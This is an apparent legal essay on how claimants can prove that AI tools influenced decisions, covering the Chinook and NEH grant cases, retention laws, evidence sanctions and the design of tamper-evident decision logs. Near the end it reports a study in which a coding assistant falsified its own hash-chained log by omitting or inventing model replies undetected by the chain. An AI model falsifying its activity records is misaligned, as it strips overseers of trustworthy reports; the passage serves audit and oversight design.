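An applicant who suspects that an AI tool influenced a decision needs to know what the tool displayed, which warnings it attached to her file, how long the officer spent on it and who wrote the notes. The court's record may contain only the officer's name and the final text. In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), the government gave evidence that it did not keep officers' Chinook spreadsheets, and the court found no unfairness because the important notes went into the main case system. Since judicial review in Canada involves no ordinary discovery, an applicant can lose for lack of evidence that she had no way to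 obtain. A fairer rule would accept the officer's signature as proof that the officer made the decision only if the government also produces the tool's records or explains why it can't.

In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian Taxation Office argued that a computer-generated letter it had sent to a taxpayer was not a decision. An official had entered figures into a template to produce the letter. According to the letter, the taxpayer could settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, explaining that nobody had decided to waive it.

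The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only the outward expression. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law had to adapt to agencies that make decisions by computer, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

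The majority's test could help claimants in other cases, because an automatic refusal that no official considered may not be a valid decision if the statute requires an official to decide. But under the same test, a claimant can't rely on a favourable automated letter, and she may find it hard to appeal against something that is legally not a decision. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own.

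### The chatbot and the humanities grants

Claimants challenging the cancellation of humanities grants in the United States obtained the kind of records that Chinook applicants lack. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and cultural projects. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created to cut spending, ran the process. Judge McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* reconstructs it from their emails, spreadsheets and depositions.

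NEH staff had already rated grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but Justin Fox of DOGE wanted to find more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and including an explanation. It answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project celebrated the period's architecture and culture, and for a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes.

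Some of ChatGPT's answers were close to a paired test, which compares answers to the same description with one word changed. ChatGPT marked a discussion series on Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme on war literature for veterans and residents of West Texas. The two projects differed in other ways, but the comparison is still strong evidence because ChatGPT's stated reason for the first answer referred to the veterans being Chinese American.

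Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and had done nothing to stop it from discriminating by race. He called its answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify one case in which he had disagreed with a DEI rationale and kept the grant. His colleague Nate Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had read the spreadsheet descriptions but not the grant applications. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, had not known that ChatGPT was used. At his deposition, he agreed that some of ChatGPT's explanations did not identify any DEI component.

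McDonald also testified that he had been the "final decider". However, the day before most of the cancellations, he had asked Fox to spare grants whose entries showed no link to DEI, adding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside NEH's official system. McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions without any legal authority. If she had looked only at the name on the letters, as the Canadian court largely did with the visa officer, she would have reached the opposite conclusion.

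The government's first version of the administrative record contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, keyword searches or DOGE's role. In December 2025, the judge ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

On 7 May 2026, the judge granted summary judgment to the claimants. She held that the cancellations were made without authority and violated both the First Amendment, by penalising viewpoints and perceived political association, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that classifications the government adopts are its own.

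That holding avoids the difficulty private plaintiffs face in finding a motive behind software. Fox chose the question, and in his deposition he defended answers that were based on race. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about a massacre of Black people after the Civil War was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". An agency that asked a neutral question and received biased answers would be harder to sue on this basis, particularly if its staff hadn't noticed the bias.

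Many grant holders would probably have failed a strict but-for test of ChatGPT's answers. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to get it cancelled. A "No" gave little protection, because the officials listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and had marked only 1,057 of them as DEI. Roughly 400 others lost their funding without that label, and only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden were spared. Many projects with a "Yes" would therefore probably have lost their money anyway, because the previous administration had funded them. The judge held that this second reason was also unconstitutional, so it couldn't justify the cancellations.

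### What a successful claimant gets

A claimant who wins on notice or reasons may not get her money back.

| Remedy | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh decision | The usual result when a Canadian court sets aside a visa refusal | A new officer can refuse again with better reasons |
| Restored benefits | Idaho had to return budgets to their level before July 2011 while the case continued | The order was temporary |
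| Disclosure of the method | Idaho had to give participants documents behind their budget calculations | Participants still had to find the errors |
| A ban on using the tool | The Arkansas order | The state could adopt new rules |
| Damages | The Michigan and Robodebt settlements | Payment came years after the loss |

The Arkansas department eventually adopted a new rule properly, and the trial court lifted its ban. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the state's Supreme Court then dismissed the department's remaining appeal as moot because there was no live dispute left to decide. The claimants gained time and a public rule-making process, but they did not get a ruling that a formula can't set care hours.

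Idaho agreed in 2016 to develop a new budget system with input from participants. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page reports that the state has still not introduced a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. A claimant who needs care now should therefore ask for her old benefits to continue until the agency fixes its method.

If the developer won't disclose its method, a court can forbid the agency to rely on it. The Houston judge suggested this solution, which would protect the company's trade secret while preventing the district from dismissing teachers based on scores they couldn't check. The parties settled later in 2017, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

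The NEH claimants got the cancellation notices rescinded, but McMahon did not order the government to pay anyone immediately. Claims for money under a federal grant generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. She also left the Administrative Procedure Act claims undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear them.

Causation usually matters again when a claimant seeks damages. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students suspended without due process could recover only nominal damages, not exceeding one dollar, if the school would have been justified in suspending them anyway and they proved no other injury. Similarly, a benefits claimant might prove that her notice was unlawful but recover almost nothing for the lost benefits if the agency would have been justified in withholding them anyway. To recover more, she may need re-runs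 and blind reviews, which were unnecessary for challenging the notice.

Group settlements can avoid some of that work. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people falsely accused of fraud to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million. The Australian government refunded or cancelled Robodebt debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement. After a royal commission uncovered more about what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

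## Legal duties to keep records and the effect of missing ones

The humanities grant holders could reconstruct ChatGPT's role because the officials' records still existed, but applicants for Canadian visas usually can't reconstruct Chinook's. Several laws require companies to keep records of automated decisions, but they differ on whether those records must include the score or other output for each person.

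### Who must keep what

| Law | Who keeps the records | Minimum period | Applies from | Does it reach the individual output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer | 3 years from creating the record | 1 January 2027 | No; it covers version identifiers, changelogs and update notices |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | 3 years from the decision | 1 January 2027 | Not expressly; it covers records needed to show compliance |
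| California employment regulations | Employer | 4 years from the record or the decision, whichever is later | 1 October 2025 | Yes |
| Federal employment rules | Employer | 1 year from the record or the decision, whichever is later | Already in force | Yes, if the employer made or kept a record of it |
| Regulation B | Lender | 25 months from notifying the applicant | Already in force | Usually, if the lender used it to evaluate the application |
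| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Developer | 6 months for logs it controls | 2 December 2027 | Not expressly for hiring or credit tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | 6 months for logs it controls | 2 December 2027 | Not expressly for hiring or credit tools |

The Colorado General Assembly wrote a stricter record-keeping duty for developers than for deployers. A developer's records "include" version identifiers and changelogs, which list what changed between versions, while a deployer's records "may include" them.

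The two periods also start at different times. Suppose a developer writes the changelog for version 3 of its hiring tool in January 2027, and an employer uses that version to reject someone in December 2029. The employer must keep its compliance records until December 2032, but the developer could delete the changelog in January 2030, a month after the rejection.

Neither duty mentions the applicant's score. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules under the Act came closer by entitling people to obtain their final score or rank and the inputs behind it. The October draft kept that right, and Crenshaw asked the department to limit it to categories of input data, arguing that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. The right would give deployers a reason to keep scores, but they could not provide scores they had already deleted.

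The August draft also required the deployer to keep a detailed record whenever someone asked for human reconsideration and got it, covering who carried out the review and when, what evidence was available, and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision. The draft set no separate period for keeping this record, though the Act's three years would probably apply. The record describes the second review, so it may reveal little about how the first reviewer used the score.

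Deployers have another reason to keep evidence, since Colorado presumes that an output influenced the decision if a reviewer saw it. The law firm Seyfarth observed that either of the August tests for influence could require organisations to preserve evidence of independent human judgment. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules adopted in November were not yet final. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. An employer that deletes scores from January 2027 during the delay won't be able to recover them when enforcement starts.

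California's employment regulations require employers to keep "automated-decision system data", which includes a system's inputs and outputs. An applicant's score and rank, and the résumé data behind them, should all qualify.

The federal employment rule covers personnel records that an employer has "made or kept", so it should protect a stored score but doesn't require the employer to store one. A separate rule under the age discrimination statute specifically covers the results of employment tests that an employer considered.

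Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application and other recorded information it used to evaluate the applicant, but for a fully automated decision, the official commentary lets the lender keep only the information it entered into the system. An expert could use those inputs to recalculate the score, but only with the version of the model that produced it, and Regulation B does not expressly require anyone to keep that version.

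Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places. A hiring tool's developer might therefore argue that a log of errors and version changes is enough. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a claimant could still find it even if the record of her own score was deleted after six months.

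These logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and public benefits tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Tools on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

### When records expire before the claim

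The retention period should ideally last at least as long as the time allowed for suing. For credit decisions, it is much shorter.

| Claim | Time to act | Retention period | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 5 years to sue | 25 months | 35 months |
| Job discrimination under Title VII or the federal age statute | 180 or 300 days to file a charge | 1 year | None if the charge is on time |
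| Refused job under section 1981 | The state's limit for injury claims, often 2 or 3 years | 1 year | 1 or 2 years |
| Job discrimination under California law | 3 years to file a complaint | 4 years | None if the complaint is on time |

If a lender refuses a woman a loan and notifies her on 10 January 2027, it may delete her file from 10 February 2029, but she can sue until 10 January 2032. If a news investigation in 2030 reveals that the lender's model penalised women, she may still have a claim, but the lender may already have lawfully deleted her score, the model's inputs and the record of who reviewed her application.

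Regulation B extends the retention period if the lender learns that an agency is investigating it or receives notice of a lawsuit. A borrower's suspicion of discrimination doesn't extend the period, but a letter threatening to sue may create a separate duty to preserve the file.

The federal employment rule fits better with the usual deadline for filing a charge. The EEOC must notify the employer within ten days of receiving a charge, so even if one is filed on day 300, the employer should hear of it before the one-year retention period ends. The employer must then keep the relevant records until the case ends. Section 1981 requires no charge, so an employer may not learn of a race claim until long after it has deleted the applications.

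European deadlines vary more. A rejected applicant in Germany generally has two months to make a discrimination claim in writing and three more to sue, so logs kept for six months would usually last long enough. In France, the limit for a job discrimination claim is five years.

### When a duty to preserve evidence begins

Apart from these fixed periods, a party in a United States court must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The leading example is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), in which an equities trader sued a bank for sex discrimination. She filed her charge in August 2001, but the judge held that the bank's duty had begun by April of that year because almost everyone who worked with her expected her to sue.

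Nobody is likely to expect a lawsuit when a system automatically rejects an applicant at 1:50 a.m. An employer that rejects 50,000 people a year knows in a general way that one of them might sue, but that usually isn't enough to trigger the duty to preserve evidence. A preservation letter that alleges discrimination is much more likely to trigger it. Once the duty begins, the employer has to suspend any scheduled deletion of relevant data, including data the employer controls on a developer's servers.

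A company's own legal arguments can also determine when its duty to preserve records began. Work-product protection covers material prepared because a party expects litigation. If a developer withholds a March 2026 bias test on that ground, it can hardly claim that it had no reason to preserve the underlying data until it was sued in September. This argument would not automatically apply to Workday, which won its dispute over bias tests on attorney-client privilege, because that privilege doesn't depend on expecting a lawsuit.

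### What Rule 37(e) allows

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) determines what a federal court can do about lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have preserved the records for litigation, lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace them. The remedies depend on whether the loss harmed the other side and whether the party intended it.

| What happened to the applicant's score | Likely result |
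|---|---|
| Routine deletion removed it before the employer expected a dispute | No sanction |
| Routine deletion removed it after her letter because nobody told the IT staff | Measures to repair the harm to her case |
| A manager deleted it to keep her from using it | The court may presume that the score was unfavourable to the employer, or even decide the case against it |
| The employer deleted it, but the developer still has a copy | No sanction under Rule 37(e) |

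In the second case, the judge might let the applicant tell the jury about the loss and stop the employer's recruiter from testifying about what the score was. But the judge could not tell jurors to presume that the lost record would have helped her.

If a conventional scoring model's score is lost, a re-run may count as a replacement if the developer still has the inputs and the same version of the model. A re-run is a weaker substitute for a language model's lost output, because it can't show what the recruiter read on the day.

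The intent requirement dates from 2015, when the rule's drafters rejected decisions that had allowed an adverse inference when records were lost through negligence. They reasoned that someone who destroys a record to keep it out of court probably thinks it is damaging, whereas an accidental loss is no evidence of what the record contained. They also wanted to stop companies from keeping enormous amounts of data just because they feared sanctions.

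That reasoning is sound as inference, but it leaves the applicant to suffer much of the harm from the employer's carelessness. A lost score can defeat her age claim, even though the employer chose the deletion settings. Courts can reduce this unfairness by readily using the milder measures, which don't require intent.

Leaving automatic deletion switched on can be evidence of intent. In litigation over Google's app store, Judge Donato found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which disappeared after 24 hours, and that it had intended to deprive its opponents of the evidence. In 2023 he let the jury infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google.

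Breaking a retention law doesn't automatically satisfy Rule 37(e). In *Hicks v. Gates Rubber* (1987), an employer had destroyed records in breach of the federal employment rule, and the federal appeals court that covers Colorado held that the employee was entitled to a presumption that the records would have helped her. That case came decades before the present Rule 37(e), whose drafters noted that breaching a separate duty does not itself prove a failure to take reasonable steps for the lawsuit. Under the current rule, if an applicant's electronic scores were lost because an employer ignored California's four-year rule, the applicant would still need evidence of intent to obtain that presumption in federal court.

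The rule also applies only to parties. The court held that Workday neither controlled nor possessed its customers' applicant data, so the Mobley plaintiffs would struggle to have Workday punished if a customer deleted that data. A subpoena would give the customer a clear reason to stop deleting it.

Rule 37(e) deals with lost records, so it offers little help if a system never saved an applicant's rank. A court can sometimes order a party to start recording such data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued a website they accused of aiding piracy. The judge ordered the site to save data about users' requests, which its servers held only briefly in memory, but declined to punish it for not saving the data earlier. A similar order against an employer could capture future rankings but not the one that placed the applicant 310th.

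### Inferring adverse impact from missing data

If an employer hasn't kept the required data on adverse impact, the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, allow federal enforcement agencies to infer that its selection process had such an impact. The agencies don't have to find that the employer destroyed records on purpose.

An agency can infer adverse impact from missing records only if the group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market. Suppose Black workers make up 20 percent of the qualified local workforce but 5 percent of a company's warehouse staff, and the company has no record of how many Black applicants its screening tool rejected. The agency could infer adverse impact from the gap and the missing data. If Black workers made up 20 percent of the staff, the missing data alone would not be enough.

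This allocates risk sensibly, since the employer can collect pass rates and the applicants can't. However, the guidelines don't directly help with an age claim like Mobley's. They also call for data on each step only when the whole process has an adverse impact. An employer with balanced final hires might therefore have no data on its AI tool, even though *Connecticut v. Teal* allows applicants to challenge that tool separately.

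Federal agencies are unlikely to use the inference soon because they are giving disparate-impact cases low priority. A private plaintiff can argue that a court should draw the same inference, but the guideline is addressed to the agencies and doesn't bind judges.

### The ChatGPT logs

Keeping more data can conflict with people's privacy, as a copyright case against OpenAI showed in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company and wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days after a user deleted them. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

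On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users who had no part in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs after 26 September, but it had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

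The publishers' argument about deleted chats applies to hiring data too. If older applicants ask an employer to erase their files more often than younger ones do, the remaining files may misrepresent how the tool treats older people. An order to keep everything would avoid that bias, but the employer would then hold thousands of people's work histories, and perhaps medical details, for longer than the applicants wanted.

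A sample of records can reduce the conflict when the question concerns a group. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. A similar sample of applications could show whether a tool gave older people lower scores. It could not prove what score a particular applicant received, so the employer would still have to preserve the file of anyone who had threatened to sue.

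In Europe, the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and data protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data necessary for legal claims. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets a person require a company to keep data she needs for her own claim, even if the company no longer needs it. A rejected applicant would need to make that request before the employer's normal deletion date, and asking for erasure first may destroy her best evidence.

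### Europe's attempts to ease the burden of proof

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to win compensation for harm involving AI, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

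The directive would have given claimants limited help when a person made the decision with advice from an AI system. Its main presumption was that a company's fault, such as failing to check training data, had caused the AI system's output, such as a low score. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her harm. The proposal's introductory text also excluded harm from a human decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The directive would therefore probably not have covered an applicant rejected by a recruiter who had seen her score.

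The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she is trying to prove is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

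The presumption for failing to disclose doesn't depend on intent, unlike the one in Rule 37(e). The directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of non-professional data. It therefore doesn't cover the financial loss from a refused job or loan, or discrimination by itself. A patient might have a claim against a software manufacturer if its defective software led an insurer to end her care and her health got worse as a result, but she might still have to deal with the argument that a physician made the decision.

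Older European discrimination law is more useful to a rejected applicant. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice applied a similar approach to a pay system that employees couldn't understand. Once a woman showed that women earned less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove its system was not discriminatory.

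The Court went a little further in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a 45-year-old software developer born in Russia, applied twice for the same job in Germany, and the company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. The Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what basis. But a national court could treat the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. An applicant could make the same argument if an employer wouldn't disclose her AI score, provided she had other evidence, such as qualifications that clearly matched the job. For loans, EU legislation shifts the burden of proof in this way for race and sex but not for age, so a borrower alleging age discrimination has to rely on national law.

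## How to design a decision record

A decision record is best designed around the questions a court will ask. These include whether the system produced an output about this person, whether the reviewer saw it before deciding, what else the reviewer considered, whether a different input would have changed the output, and whether a different output would have changed the decision. Retention laws are a weaker guide because they set how long companies must keep records, but few specify what an outsider would need to reconstruct a single decision.

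*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that before a company makes a claim about its AI, it should work out how someone could check it. Nobody can check Zhao's example, "a person approves every external email", until the company specifies the policy, the emails and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records. A lender that says "a loan officer decides every refusal" has the same problem. The claim might mean that an officer opened each file, or only that an officer could have overruled the system, and the lender's logs may not show either.

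ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a final draft in September 2026. Colorado deployers have a more immediate reason to plan their records, because under the August draft of the state's rules, the Department of Law would treat a deployer as breaching its disclosure duty if the deployer couldn't explain how a tool materially influenced a decision.

### What the developer keeps

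- Version identifiers, with the dates on which each deployer used each version. An expert needs these to know which version to re-run.
- The weights of each version, or a copy that the developer can restore, together with the software needed to run it. An old model may not work with newer software.
- Default settings, such as a standard cut-off or an auto-reject feature that is on unless the deployer turns it off. These help a court divide responsibility between the two companies.
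- Changelogs, including minor fixes. The Colorado General Assembly exempted bug fixes that don't materially affect outputs from the duty to notify deployers, but a developer can be wrong about which fixes those are.
- Test results for each version, including error rates and comparisons between groups.
- Retirement dates, which tell the parties how long they have to run tests.

A developer that builds its tool on another company's model should keep that model's version identifier too. The August draft would also require the developer to obtain the other company's documentation, where reasonable, and pass it on to deployers.

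### What the deployer keeps

- The inputs as received, with the source of each. If staff later correct an error, the record should still contain the original value.
- The complete output and the time the system produced it. For a ranking, this includes the applicant's rank and the number of people ranked.
- The cut-offs, filters and other settings in force, and who chose them.
- What the reviewer saw and when, including the screen layout. A red "decline" banner may influence a reviewer more than a small number in a corner.
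- The reviewer's action and reasons, and the documents the reviewer opened.
- The final decision, the notice sent to the affected person, and any later changes.

### Extra fields for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was live in that channel, which prompt template and generation settings it used, and who approved the release. According to the paper, this information is often scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

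One proposal is to keep a single chronological log of technical changes and approvals. The proposal acknowledges that this log provides traceability but "not causal explanation". To test causation, an expert also needs the material from the individual decision.

| Item to keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | The deployer told the model to prefer recent graduates |
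| Full prompt, exactly as sent | The software cut off the last page of a long résumé |
| Copies of retrieved documents | The model read a web page that has since changed |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | The model looked up someone with a similar name |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | How much the output might vary between runs |
| Every reply, including any the software discarded | An earlier reply recommended an interview |

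Designers of decision records can easily overlook the replies that a system discards. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that let language models carry out software tasks. One program, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked again, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. A hiring tool that asks again whenever a reply is in the wrong format could leave a favourable answer out of its records in the same way.

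### A complete record for a refused loan

Suppose a lender automatically refuses applicants who score below 580 and approves those who score at least 660 and meet its minimum income. A loan officer decides the cases in between. In a random sample of those cases, the lender hides the output until the officer has recorded a first view. This record comes from that sample.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
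|---|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213, received 3 March 2027, 09:02 | Which decision is in dispute? |
| Inputs | Income $4,100 a month; debts $18,600; copy of the credit bureau's file | What information did the system use? |
| Version | Loan Score 4.2.1 | What should an expert re-run? |
| Output | Score 612, "decline", 09:03:11 | Did the system produce an output about her? |
| Cut-offs | 580 and 660, set by the credit committee on 11 January | Did a rule decide the case, or did it go to a person? |
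| Other rules | Minimum income $3,000 a month: met | Was there another reason to refuse her? |
| Reviewer | Officer 27, who may approve loans up to $25,000 | Could the reviewer disagree with the output? |
| Documents opened | Credit file, 10:14; payslips, 10:16 | What else did the reviewer consider? |
| First view | "Approve", 10:18:40 | What would the reviewer have decided without the output? |
| Output displayed | Score and "decline", 10:18:52, screen layout 12 | Did the output reach the reviewer, and when? |
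| Final decision | "Refuse", 10:20:15 | What did the reviewer decide? |
| Reasons | "Debts too high for income" | How did the reviewer justify the decision? |
| Notice | Letter sent at 10:31, with the same reason | What did the lender tell her? |
| Integrity check | Hash of this entry and of the one before it | Has anyone changed the record since? |

The officer had already seen the borrower's debts and income when he recorded "approve". He changed his mind within 83 seconds of seeing the output and opened no other document in that time. This is strong evidence that the output changed the decision, though it doesn't show that the change was unlawful or unwise.

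The borrower later discovers that $6,000 of the debt belongs to someone else. An expert can subtract that amount, re-run version 4.2.1 and see whether she reaches 660, the score needed for automatic approval.

### What three missing fields would cost

If the lender hadn't stored the officer's first view, the record would show that the system recommended refusal and the officer refused, but not whether he copied the recommendation or reached the same conclusion from the credit file. Records for all applications outside the sample have this gap.

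Without the time at which the officer saw the output, a court couldn't tell whether he saw it at all. The lender could argue that he never looked at the score and had second thoughts about the borrower's debts, but the missing time wouldn't prove either that he looked or that he didn't. Zhao makes this point with an email whose approval record was lost with the log. The missing record doesn't prove that nobody approved the email, so an auditor should report the question as undecidable.

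If the record omitted the version identifier, the borrower could still show that the output changed the officer's mind, but she would struggle to prove that the wrong debt caused the bad output. Suppose the expert has only the current version, which scores the original inputs at 624 instead of 612. If removing the debt raises that score to 663, the expert can't say whether version 4.2.1 would also have reached 660.

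### Creating a baseline

For applications outside the sample, the best substitute for a first view is a baseline, the rate at which officers refuse similar applications without seeing the output. A lender can measure this rate before any dispute arises, much as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in their bail trial.

Suppose its officers review 50,000 files a year, and a computer randomly selects 2 percent of them, or 1,000 files, for blind review. The system still scores these files and stores the results. If officers refuse about half of the sample before seeing the output, the standard error is:

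√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.016

The measured rate is therefore probably within about three percentage points of the rate the lender would get by reviewing all its files blind.

Estimates from the sample are less precise for smaller groups. Suppose the tool recommends refusal in 30 percent of files, which gives about 300 in the sample. Officers refuse 85 percent of these files when they see the recommendation first and 40 percent when they don't. The lower limit for the probability of necessity is (0.85 − 0.40) ÷ 0.85, or 0.53, just above the 0.5 needed to show that the recommendation more likely than not caused a given refusal. But because of sampling error, the limit could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.59. A lender that expects disputes over refusals should sample a larger share of the files with "decline" recommendations and adjust for this when it calculates overall rates.

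A group that makes up a tenth of applicants would have only about 100 files in the sample, with a standard error of up to five percentage points. The lender can combine several years' results, but only if the tool and the lending rules stayed much the same.

The computer should select the sample before anyone sees the output, and it should log the selection. If managers can remove difficult files from the sample, its results no longer represent the other files.

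### Fairness to people in the sample

Hiding the tool's output can hurt an applicant it would have helped. A loan officer might refuse a borrower with an unusual work history even though the tool rates her a good risk. If the decision made without the output is final, she loses the loan because of the lender's experiment. The harm could be worse in medicine, where the hidden output might be an accurate warning.

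The lender could avoid this by deciding every case normally and sending copies of the sampled files to a second officer for blind review. But that officer would know that nothing depended on the answer and might take less care.

The procedure in the loan record is probably the better compromise. The officer writes down a first view, sees the output and then makes the final decision, so the applicant still gets whatever benefit the tool offers. The first views provide the baseline. How often officers change their minds is a poor measure of the tool's ordinary influence, because people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just written down. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.

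When an officer changes a decision from "approve" to "refuse", a senior colleague should review the file. This review gives people in the sample a small advantage, but everyone had the same chance of being selected. If senior officers often restore the approval, the lender should also re-examine refusals outside the sample, where the same mistake has probably affected many more people.

### Hash chains and outside timestamps

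A record is more convincing if the company can show that nobody edited it after the dispute began. A hash chain is one way to show this.

1. A hash function converts data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one.
2. The system writes the first log entry and calculates its hash.
3. It copies that hash into the second entry before calculating the second entry's hash, and continues in the same way. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.
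4. To check the log, anyone can recalculate all the hashes. If someone has changed the borrower's score from 612 to 572, her entry's hash no longer matches the one stored with it or the copy in the next entry.

The calculations take little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured about 22 microseconds per entry. At 20 entries per application, 50,000 applications a year would need about 22 seconds of computing. Nakrani also edited, deleted, reordered or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the check caught every change.

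A hash chain by itself doesn't protect a log from someone who controls all of it, because they can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. It also doesn't reveal that the most recent entries have been removed, because the shorter chain is still consistent. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a system for AI assistants that view a user's screen, passes its own check after such a removal, and even when it is empty.

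Outside timestamps largely fix both weaknesses. Each night, the lender sends the latest hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service doesn't receive any applicant's data. If the lender later changes or removes entries made before the timestamp, the log no longer produces the signed hash. Entries written since the last timestamp remain unprotected, but the lender can shorten that gap by sending a hash every hour. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging AI agents' actions, notes that timestamps from officially qualified providers carry a legal presumption of integrity in the EU.

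The lender also has to make sure the record is saved before it sends the refusal. If the system crashes after sending the refusal but before saving the record, there will be nothing to timestamp. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses this problem with a system that issues a receipt for each decision record it has stored durably.

### Whether the entry was true when written

Hashes and timestamps can't show that an entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a coding assistant falsify its own hash-chained log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

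A second log, which the researchers' test environment kept outside the assistant's control, did help. In one set of tests, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less effective. Annotators who saw only the records identified 37 percent of the altered ones by majority vote.

A lender can often get a second log without building one. The developer's server can record each score it sends, and the lender's system can record each score it receives. If a score appears only in the developer's log, the lender may have lost or hidden a record. If it appears only in the lender's log, it may be false. The email server can confirm when the refusal went out. Some facts have no second source. The only record of the officer's first view is what he typed, and if he has learned to type "refuse" without thinking, the entry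 will be useless even if it is properly sealed.

### Privacy and storage

Loan and job files contain sensitive information, so the log should hold as little of it as possible. Nakrani suggests storing a document's hash instead of its contents. The hash can later prove which document the lender used, but only if someone still has the document. An expert also can't re-run a model on a hash. A lender should therefore keep the documents in a separate store with restricted access and delete them once the retention period and any dispute have ended.

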